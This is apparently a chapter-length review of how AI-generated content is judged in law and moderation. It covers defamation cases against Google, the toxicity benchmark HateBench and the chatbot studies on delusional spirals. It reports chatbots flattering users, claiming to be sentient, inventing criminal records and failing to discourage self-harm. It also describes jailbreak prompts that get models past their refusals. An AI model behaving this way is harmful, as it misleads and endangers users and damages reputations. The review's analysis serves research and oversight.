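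In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that an AI system's lack of a mind does not settle whether its conduct can count as intentional in law. They point out that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's inner state. Courts use it to decide when a promise binds, whom to blame and when to impose stricter duties, and they already attribute it to corporations. Gervais and Nay don't think an AI system is a legal person, but they treat that as a separate question from whether its conduct can count as intentional for a particular purpose. If it can, they argue, the law should attribute that conduct to the people or companies the system acts for.

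They call Ayres and Balkin's position "metaphysical denial", which exaggerates the disagreement. Ayres and Balkin also want the law to ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, and both pairs hold humans responsible. The two pairs differ mainly over whether the model's behaviour is itself evidence of intent.

To show that it can be, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a small web server and put obstacles in its way, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. Courts do treat persistence as a sign of purpose in humans, but zero switches in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, the experiment tested persistence at a task, and the chatbot that insulted a minority in an answer about schools wasn't pursuing a goal through a series of obstacles. Persistence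 might help show that an agent was carrying out a harassment campaign, but it is little help in judging whether a single sentence was intended.

Attributing a chatbot's "intent" to its company could also blur the distinction between deliberate and accidental harm. A company that designs a chatbot to insult people deserves more blame than one whose chatbot does so despite careful testing. If a court attributes intent to both companies, it needs some other way to tell them apart.

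Henderson and colleagues start from a more practical worry, that nobody may be liable for a model's false statement. A company usually knows that its model makes false statements in general, but not that it will make a particular one about Brian Lee, and courts have tended to require specific knowledge. A user who trusts the model may not know that the statement is false either. Attempts to fix the model could even make the company's position worse, because human feedback on false statements can show that the company knew about them.

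They would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements when designing the model, and companies that followed best practice would get a safe harbour. They reject strict liability, which they think could shut down the industry. They also suggest a duty to act on complaints about persistent errors, though they acknowledge that there is often nothing to take down because the model writes a new answer each time.

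A legislature can't abolish the actual malice rule, because the Supreme Court derived it from the First Amendment. The courts would have to accept that it doesn't apply, or applies differently, when a model wrote the statement. Ayres and Balkin face the same obstacle. A safe harbour also means that if a company follows every standard practice and its model still calls an innocent man a rapist, he bears the loss. The industry will also have had a large part in deciding which practices are standard.

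### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's name and the German word for "scam". An AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with its search results, answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google and then sued.

On 28 May, Munich's regional court granted most of the injunction the plaintiffs wanted (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts have long treated search engines as indirectly responsible for the pages they link to, so search engines have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because it considered the AI overview to be Google's own statement. The overview organised and evaluated the material in its own words, and made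 claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

This kind of liability doesn't require fault, so the court could treat the sentence as Google's without finding that anyone at Google had meant it or even known about it. The court also pointed out that the publishers would otherwise have lacked full protection, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made.

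The ruling is preliminary and orders Google to stop making these claims, but it does not award damages. The court did not fully rule out requiring companies to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained twice. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026) quotes Google's 12 June announcement that it would appeal.

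Vetrugno sees German courts converging on this result and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt decision is weaker support than the others. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, that court accepted that Google could be liable in principle but dismissed the claim, because the overview was not false when read in full. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question for the whole country.

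### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely described him as a sex offender and a convicted criminal, among other things. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware court denied Google's motion to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. For the purposes of the motion, Judge Adams (2026) assumed that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and considered only whether he could conceivably win. The court didn't decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google conceded the point for this motion alone.

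Both sides accepted, again for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, had pointed out when he sued that the knowledge in question must be Google's, not the AI's. Adams specifies that Starbuck must show that the people at Google responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. His lawyers sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 outputs. The judge thought it possible that the letters identified the same false statements, and that the responsible staff received the letters and did nothing.

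Starbuck also relies on an output in which the AI "admitted" to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams declined to disregard this output before the parties had exchanged evidence, since the AI might conceivably be able to examine its own programming. But the output is poor evidence of what any executive intended, because a model that makes up criminal convictions can also make up a confession. Google made a similar argument about the AI's claim that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users.

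Google had pointed to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won in 2025. But the Georgia court ruled after seeing evidence, including the warnings shown to the user, and found nothing to show that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck may have the same difficulty later. For now, the Delaware court has kept the traditional question about a human state of mind, which the Munich court could avoid because it was only ordering Google to stop.

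### Moderators can't read minds either

One might object that little of this matters for moderation, because moderators almost never know what a human poster meant. They read the words, perhaps look at the account, and guess. Courts do something similar. Gervais and Nay cite a famous American contract case in which a man said he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. If outward signs are enough to judge what people write, they might be enough to judge what models write.

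Much of moderation doesn't depend on what an author meant. A rule against comparing ethnic groups to vermin can apply to the words alone, and so can an exemption for text that plainly condemns such comparisons. AI providers also sometimes have better evidence of intent than platforms do, because they can see the prompt, which may state outright that the user wants a villain's speech or a leaflet. A platform usually sees only the finished post.

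A moderator's guess about what an author meant can be right or wrong only if the author meant something. If a moderator mistakes a user's sarcasm for sincerity, the user can appeal and explain, and the platform can correct the error. But when a chatbot insults a minority unprompted, the moderator can't have misread its intention, because it had none. A definition that lists observable features can avoid this problem, but it has to leave intention out rather than infer it more carefully.

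Intention also helps predict whether someone will repeat an insult. A person who sincerely calls a minority vermin will probably do so again, so suspending his account makes sense. With a model, the developer can estimate the chance of a repeat more directly by running the same prompt a few hundred times and counting how often the insult appears. If it appears often, the remedy is to change the model, and suspending the user who asked about schools would make no sense.

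When an AI system makes a threat, what it can do matters more than what it intends. A chatbot that can only produce text can't carry out a threat to hurt its user, though the words may still frighten her. An AI agent with access to her email can carry out a threat to publish her messages, and its deployer should cut off that access without waiting to decide whether the agent meant it.

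## How well text classifiers trained on human writing judge generated text

A text classifier trained on human writing may work less well on generated text. It gives the same words the same score whoever wrote them, but words are useful evidence only because of how people write. In a comment section, someone who swears at length about an ethnic group is usually hostile to it, whereas a language model may swear because it was instructed to.

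### A definition made for comments

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). In *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), Rauh, Mellor and colleagues examined what Jigsaw's definition of toxicity measures when it is applied to model output instead of comments.

The definition concerns harm to readers, who may leave the discussion. Most benchmarks for language models instead measure harm to the people a text describes, whether or not those people read it. This was true of 14 of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues surveyed. The two kinds of harm don't always occur together. An angry complaint about a printer harms no group, and a polite paragraph arguing that immigrants are less intelligent might not make anyone leave a discussion.

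Readers may react differently to an insult if they know a model wrote it, and there were no settled norms about this in 2022. A moderation tool for human comments has to tolerate some rudeness to protect free speech. Models have no right to free speech, so a developer could reasonably filter their output more strictly.

Perspective also scores a text without the text that came before it. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has launched some faulty experiments and adds, "They should all be killed." Alone, this looks like a call for murder. Human comments have this problem too, but a model's answer often makes little sense without the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 90 words, and that its documentation didn't mention this limit. A long story that turned hateful in its third paragraph could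 therefore get a low score.

### Agreement with human readers

Rauh and colleagues make an argument about what the scores mean, but they don't establish how often the scores are wrong. Some teams that checked Perspective against human readers were fairly satisfied with it. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, judged it accurate enough for the study's purpose. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), three researchers labelled a sample of generated texts as potentially offensive or not. With Perspective as a fourth annotator and a threshold of 0.3, Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, close to perfect agreement. Agreement may be lower at 0.5, the threshold many benchmarks use.

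*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, a large benchmark suite, chose Perspective over newer detectors because researchers had studied its limitations thoroughly. This reason is defensible because evaluators can allow for known errors.

Perspective's errors become harder to allow for once developers use it to reduce a model's toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that after toxicity reduction, Perspective's scores correlated much less well with human judgments among the texts it rated most toxic. This is probably because the reduction removes most of the truly toxic texts, so false positives make up a larger share of those that still score highly. Perspective would then be least informative about models that developers have already made safer.

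Hartmann and colleagues describe a related problem with using the same tool to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. Perspective wrongly flags a disproportionate amount of African-American English and of writing about gay people. Filtering with it therefore removes more of this writing, and the model learns less about how these groups express themselves. Grading the model with Perspective can't reveal the loss, because a model that shares Perspective's mistakes will score well.

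### What ends on 31 December 2026

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. The results of those 61 are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity benchmark, so a model could appear safer than another just because it was tested later.

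Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it won't directly help users move to another tool. Once the service ends, nobody will be able to score a new model's outputs on the old scale or recompute an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help people check past work, and have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

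The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it can change, as Perspective's did.

### HateBench

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of older classifiers on generated text in *HATEBENCH*. They gave six language models six short requests about each of 34 identity groups. Three requests were positive or neutral, such as "Say something good about" the group, and three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. They made each request three times on its own and three times with each of two jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals.

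This produced 11,016 outputs, which three of the researchers labelled using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Two labelled each output, and the third settled disagreements. They discarded 3,178 refusals and kept 7,838 samples, of which 3,641 were hateful. About 91% of the hateful samples came from jailbroken models.

They then ran eight detectors. For Perspective, they used its "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than the toxicity score that most benchmarks use. They also ran the detectors on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Each F1 score below is the average of two, one for recognising hateful samples and one for harmless ones.

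| Detector | All generated text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
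| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

### The fall on GPT-4

Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's. Its accuracy on harmless samples fell from 0.815 to 0.463, so it wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless text. Shen and colleagues think the lower F1 score probably means that existing detectors can't identify hate speech from more capable models, but their own figures suggest otherwise. The share of hateful samples Perspective caught can be calculated from its F1 score, its error rate on harmless text and the number of samples of each kind.

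| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful samples | 1,079 | 321 |
| Harmless samples | 422 | 726 |
| Harmless samples containing profanity | 17% | 53% |
| Harmless samples that Perspective flagged | 18.5% | 53.7% |
| Hateful samples that Perspective caught (inferred) | about 94% | about 98% |

Perspective apparently missed a smaller share of GPT-4's hate speech than of GPT-3.5's, and its F1 score fell because of false positives. The different mix of samples explains only a little of the fall, since Perspective's F1 on GPT-4's samples would have been about 0.84 if it had made errors at the same rates as on GPT-3.5's text.

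Swearing probably caused most of the false alarms. Both jailbreak prompts require at least two swear words in every sentence, and Shen and colleagues used them with the friendly requests as well as the hostile ones. In one case, GPT-4 praised women's talent for multitasking in profane language, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged the text as hate. GPT-4 may have sworn more than GPT-3.5 because it was better at following instructions.

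Ordinary users rarely ask for two swear words per sentence, so 0.621 is a poor estimate of how Perspective would do on typical GPT-4 output. But the weakness is real. *Whispering Experts* (2024) cites earlier studies that found Perspective very sensitive to profanity and to the names of identity groups. Swearing is a reasonable sign of hostility in the comments Perspective learned from. Treating it as a sign of hostility elsewhere is an evidential assumption, and the jailbreak prompts made that assumption false.

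Shen and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's text was less natural and had a more varied vocabulary. These differences may have contributed, but a classifier trained on human posts could still cope with them. TweetHate, which was trained on 13 collections of tweets, had its score fall only from 0.840 to 0.824.

### Better scores on generated text

In the HateBench table, all eight detectors did worse on human comments than on generated text as a whole, which is more surprising than the fall on GPT-4. Across the 48 pairings of eight detectors with six language models, the detector scored higher on the generated text than on human comments in 46. The exceptions were Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT, an older model from Meta.

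The original version of Detoxify was trained only on Wikipedia comments. It scored 0.737 on Wikipedia comments it hadn't seen, 0.595 on human comments from other sites, and 0.782 on generated text. The samples differ in more than their source, but changing websites seems to have hurt the classifier's performance more than switching from human to generated text, so it can be misleading to blame a classifier's errors on AI.

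Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and got similar overall results on the original samples; Perspective, for example, scored 0.819. The detectors again did worse on human comments, where Perspective scored 0.484 and the best detector, TweetHate, scored 0.663. Most detectors scored at least 0.1 lower on human comments than they had in the original study.

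Becker and colleagues also generated new samples with the original six models and three others. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hate speech, even with the jailbreak prompts, while Mistral-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful samples. They nevertheless conclude that detectors do significantly worse on newer models such as GPT-5. On the new samples, detectors could do worse on GPT-5-nano only by raising more false alarms, because it produced no hate speech for them to miss.

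### Why generated hate might be easier to recognise

The better scores are probably due in part to the prompts. A model asked to say something toxic about Hindus will probably name them and insult them openly. A human commenter can rely on sarcasm, slang or the previous comment, and may not name the group at all. Models' toxic writing is also less varied than people's, according to *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025). In the same study, GPT-4.1 compared models trained to detoxify text, and more often than not it rated the one trained on human-labelled data above those trained on generated examples.

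Jailbreaking is a less certain explanation. Shen and colleagues found that detectors did about as well or slightly better on jailbroken output, and suggested that this output was more openly toxic. But Becker and colleagues found that every detector's F1 was at least 0.1 lower on jailbroken output.

The human comments may also have been a harder test for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. Three specialists labelled the original generated samples, but 11,143 crowd workers labelled the human comments, and inconsistent labels lower every detector's score. The share of hateful items, which affects F1, may also have differed between the two sets. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best F1, apparently on generated text, which would further lower scores on the human comments.

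Using AI to label samples can favour a particular detector. Becker and colleagues had too many new samples to label by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It agreed with human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900, and its most common error was to call harmless text hateful. On the new set, OpenAI's latest moderation model had the highest F1, 0.891, compared with 0.835 for Perspective. On the original set, which people had labelled, the OpenAI model scored 0.838 and TweetHate scored 0.844. Becker and colleagues suspect that GPT-5-mini and the moderation model agreed partly because both came from OpenAI. This can't explain why the original study found generated text easier to classify, since that study used human labels.

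A fairer comparison would have people and models write responses to the same prompts, and have the same annotators label them without knowing who wrote which. Neither study did this, so neither shows that generated hate speech is easier to detect in general. But they are strong evidence against the claim that classifiers trained on human writing can't recognise it. The better classifiers catch most open hatred in generated text, at least when nobody is rewording it to evade them. They have more trouble with harmless text that contains common signs of hatred, such as swear words or the name of a minority.

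### Harmless text about identity groups

The word "gay" affected the scores of Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate more than any other word that Shen and colleagues tested. Perspective performed better on human comments about gay people (0.804) than on those about straight people (0.757), but much worse on generated text about gay people (0.667) than on generated text about straight people (0.834).

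Becker and colleagues found that nearly all their detectors wrongly flagged a lot of text about gay people, including "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." They report 508 false alarms by Perspective and only 87 correct flags. Those figures add up to more than the 314 samples about gay people in their new dataset, so it is unclear which texts they counted. The original study's results didn't show this over-flagging, and Becker and colleagues blame their own choice of thresholds for it.

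Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five moderation systems for this kind of error: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Google Cloud's text moderation, Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude. The last two are language models that receive the rules as text. For systems that return a yes-or-no flag, the audit defines speech suppression for a group as a ratio:

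suppression = false-positive rate for harmless text about the group / false-positive rate for all harmless text

A value of 2 means a system wrongly flags text about the group twice as often as harmless text overall. For systems that return only scores, the audit compares median scores in the same way.

The researchers used four datasets of online comments and similar short texts, totaling 543,859 items, and three datasets that they call generative AI data, totaling 23,722 items. They tagged items that were about any of nine groups: men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each system.

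| System | Based on | Online comments | "Generative AI" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Flags | Non-Christians, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | Flags | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christians, 2.35 |
| Claude | Flags | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google Cloud | Scores | Non-Christians, 1.20 | Non-Christians, 3.58 |
| Perspective | Scores | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

A group can have a higher ratio but a lower error rate, because each ratio is relative to the overall error rate on its dataset. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless online comments but only 3% of the harmless generative AI data. The ratio of 5.05 for men in the generative AI data therefore means that it flagged about 15% of harmless texts about men. The ratio of 2.19 for non-Christians in the online comments means that it flagged about 44% of harmless comments about them.

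The "generative AI" label is also misleading, because most of that data consists of summaries of films and television episodes that people wrote for sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb. Proebsting and colleagues chose them because they resemble the stories that users might ask a model to write, and counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers of 13 or 14. The audit is therefore better evidence about fiction than about generated text. After accounting for length and identity group, the odds of a false flag were lower on this data than on online comments, by 56% for Llama Guard, 89% for Claude and 95% for OpenAI's service. Proebsting and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have been easier to judge.

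The high ratios for men may be due more to violent plots than to the mention of men. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring items from the generative AI data for each system. Violence was the most common theme for every system except Llama Guard, whose errors mostly fitted no theme. If films about men contain more shootings, a system that flags violence too readily will flag those films more often, even if the mention of men doesn't affect its scores.

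One of the older datasets avoids this problem because it inserts different identity terms into the same short phrases. On these phrases, OpenAI's ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, probably because OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar artificial examples. It was still 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people, so the words for sexual orientation were enough to cause errors. Perspective's ratios for these groups were 3.6 and 2.28. Llama Guard and Claude had ratios below 1 for both, but Claude's was 5.15 for white people.

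The systems tended to wrongly flag text about disabled people as self-harm, text about gay or straight people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. In a statistical model that accounted for the other groups and text length, harmless text about non-Christians had three to five times the odds of a false flag from OpenAI's service, Claude and Llama Guard.

These errors can harm users more when the classifier filters a chatbot's output. A platform can send a doubtful comment to a human reviewer or restore it after an appeal. As Proebsting and colleagues point out, a filter on generated text has to decide immediately and without human help, so a user who asks for a story about a Muslim family may never see the version it blocked.

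## The assumption of a single item published to an audience

Some harms appear only across many texts, so a classifier can score every text correctly and still miss them. Platforms mostly moderate one post at a time. A user writes the post, many people may see it, and the platform decides whether to keep hosting it. When someone talks to a chatbot, the company's own model writes the text, usually only one person reads it, and any harm may take hundreds of messages to develop.

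### A thousand doctors

Rauh and colleagues define an instance harm as a single output or interaction that is harmful by itself, such as a slur. A distributional harm comes from outputs that are harmful in aggregate. Their example is the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself. But a model may do harm overall if it makes doctors male far more often than not when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

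Suppose users ask a model for 1,000 short stories about a doctor, and the doctor is a man in 900 of them and a woman in 100. A moderator reads every story, finds no insults and no claims that women can't practise medicine, and correctly passes them all. The violation rate is 0%, but it would be the same if the split were 500 to 500, so it doesn't measure the skew.

One story is weak evidence of a skew, because this model writes about a male doctor only 1.8 times as often as an even-handed model would (0.9/0.5). A set of 20 stories with 18 or more men is much stronger evidence, since an even-handed model would produce one only about once in 5,000 sets. Removing stories would also be a poor remedy. To get an even split, the moderator would have to delete 800 of the 900 stories about men, with no reason to pick any particular one.

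Human-made content is skewed too. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media represent women as younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. A platform has some excuse for ignoring this, because huge numbers of people made the images independently. But a model's outputs all come from one system, and its developer can measure the skew and retrain the model. According to Walsh's summary for UC Berkeley, when ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés, it made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them less work experience. Nobody could detect that pattern from a single résumé, because applicants' ages vary by decades.

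Calling a set of outputs skewed also requires a reference to compare it with. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared generated pictures of people in 20 occupations with American workforce statistics. Every image model it tested drew programmers as men at least 97% of the time. For cleaners, the size of the gap depends on who counts as a cleaner. The study's main reference figure, 46% women, averages janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Models that drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures were 26 to 38 percentage points below that average, but only 9 to 21 points below the figure for janitors alone. Some people would also object to a perfect match with the workforce, because it would reproduce existing inequality. A rule about distributions therefore has to specify the right proportions, which a rule about single posts does not.

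Scores for single items can't replace this comparison. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, analysed 450,000 completions by 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The gap in how favourably the models portrayed different groups tended to be larger in later models (ρ = 0.55, p = 0.034). Toxicity scores from Detoxify had no reliable relationship with release date (ρ = −0.23, p = 0.42). These figures support the paper's claim that representational harm grows, but not its claim that toxicity falls, and 15 models from one company is a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low toxicity score as evidence of equal treatment.

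Researchers have known for years that some harms appear only across many outputs. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues surveyed in 2022, 13 measure these distributional harms. A safety classifier that scores one output at a time can't measure them, however accurate it is.

### Conversations in which every message passes

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot every evening about his new theory of physics. It replies that the idea is original and asks a thoughtful question. No ordinary harm category covers that reply, and most people would be glad to get it. After three months of such replies, he has left his job to work on the theory and stopped seeing his friends.

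*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because people already attached to a chatbot may both flirt more and stay longer.

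All 19 people in the study had reported harm, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show how often the same flattery is harmless. A model labeled each message, given only the three previous messages as context. The percentages therefore show how often individual messages contain warning signs, not how a delusion builds up.

OpenAI has tried to define such problems for its own models with three "taxonomies", described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These are detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and shouldn't respond.

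| Taxonomy | What it looks for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Signs of psychosis or mania, and milder signs such as isolated delusions | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including signs that are clear only in aggregate | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | 0.15% | 0.03% |

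The first row covers only possible emergencies involving psychosis or mania. In the second row, the figure for users includes explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs.

Emotional reliance is the least like a traditional harm category. A user can write that they prefer the chatbot to real people, and the chatbot can reply warmly, without either message breaking a rule. Whether the attachment harms the user's relationships depends on the rest of their life, which the chat may never mention.

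The unit also affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania occur in 1 in 10,000 messages, but in 7 in 10,000 weekly users. Both figures are uncertain because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the signs are so rare. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

Clinicians who judged whether the model's replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they were about equally strict, correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of at most 0.42 to 0.54, similar to the moderate agreement among UnsafeBench's annotators. Experts can evidently recognise many bad replies, but the definition leaves a lot to their professional judgment.

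OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows failures that the older categories had missed. For difficult test prompts, it reports the share of replies that broke no policy. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.800 on non-violent hate and 0.874 on self-harm intent. On two new tests, which didn't exist when that version launched, it scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. An October update raised these scores to 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI had built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the August scores exaggerate how poorly the model performed in ordinary use. But a developer that tested only the older categories would not have measured these failures.

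### Whether longer conversations make replies worse

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length more directly in *DelusionEval*. They took conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and replayed them to a range of models. At each of the user's turns, the model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote the next reply, which another model scored. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm. That share rose to 41.1% when the model also received the 350 messages that came before.

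Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so part of the rise may come from which conversations qualified. A separate analysis controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way in the conversation. Each additional 100 messages still increased delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and reduced replies that discouraged harm by about 4.

All the models gave delusional replies less often than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but newer models weren't reliably better than older ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave such replies about 50% of the time, and the older GPT-4-turbo 32.3%. GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. But the researchers had deliberately chosen conversations that went badly, and GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, gave delusional ones only 50.3% of the time when they ran it again.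 It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's rate with that 50.3%. Because every transcript contained an earlier model's replies, the test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have encouraged the delusion from the start.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models against rules on social behaviour, such as not flattering users and not claiming human experiences. It used 969 opening messages and 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable but a later one had not. All 15 models tested on both broke a rule in a larger share of the conversations than of the opening messages. Grok-4.7, the best model, broke a rule in 39% of the conversations and 32% of the opening messages.

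A model that writes more replies has more chances to break a rule, so this rise isn't evidence that later replies are worse. If Grok-4.7 had an independent 32% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it would break at least one in 54% of conversations with two replies (1 − 0.68²). Real replies aren't independent, and the conversations differ from the opening messages in other ways, but the extra chances could easily account for the rise. Huang and colleagues also left out the requirements that depend on long-term use, such as supporting limits on a user's time, and kept those one can judge from a single response.

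Giving the model more context solves part of the problem. An ordinary question can be dangerous if the user described a plan to hurt someone an hour earlier, and a model that considers the earlier message can refuse. But the warning may have come in a different chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still fails.

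Context helps most when some message contains a warning sign. The man with the physics theory may never send such a message, and each flattering reply may look fine even to someone who has read the whole conversation. To catch his case, a rule would have to cover the pattern across replies, for example by limiting how long a chatbot can praise an idea without raising an objection. Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary and would annoy people whose ideas are good.

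### An audience of one

*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, explains that platforms intervene more aggressively when a post's potential audience is larger or when the company recommends the post. Platforms also came to rely more on behaviour than on wording. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and instead track how fast and in what pattern people reshare it. Platforms have long used evidence from outside the post, but they were still deciding whether to keep that one post.

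A private chat has no resharing to track. Suppose 100,000 people see a post with dangerous medical advice, and another 100,000 people each get the same advice from a chatbot in slightly different words. If a platform sends everything with more than 10,000 views to a human reviewer, the reviewer will see the post but none of the chats, although just as many people have read the advice in chats. To measure the harm, the developer has to estimate how often the model gives this advice and multiply that rate by the number of people who ask.

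View counts also don't measure how long one person is exposed. Some people in the delusion study exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months, but each chat had only one reader. The user is usually the only person who can report a chat, because there are no bystanders, and someone who believes that a chatbot has recognised his genius sees no reason to complain.

Providers have some behavioural evidence, such as how often and for how long a person uses the service. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But heavy use is an ambiguous signal, because a novelist drafting a book may spend as many hours with a chatbot as someone who is losing touch with reality.

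A small audience doesn't mean that the reader is the only person at risk. Rauh and colleagues distinguish four recipients of harm:

| Recipient | Who it is | Example in a private chat |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or group the text refers to | A chatbot tells an employer that an applicant has a criminal record, and it is wrong |
| Reader | Whoever reads the output | A chatbot reinforces its user's delusion |
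| Author | The person or group the text appears to come from | A translation turns a polite message into an insult |
| Society | People in general, when the text refers to nobody | A chatbot helps with weapons research |

In the employer's case, a single reader can deny the applicant a job, and the applicant may never find out why. Reach measures how many people saw a text, but this harm depends on what one reader can do. The ChatGPT résumé study raises the same concern, because the model also rated older male applicants as more qualified.

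The author is the easiest of the four to overlook because platforms normally assume that a post's author chose the words. Rauh and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that inserted sexually explicit passages into users' stories. A moderator who assumed a user wrote those passages could punish the user for model output that had embarrassed them.

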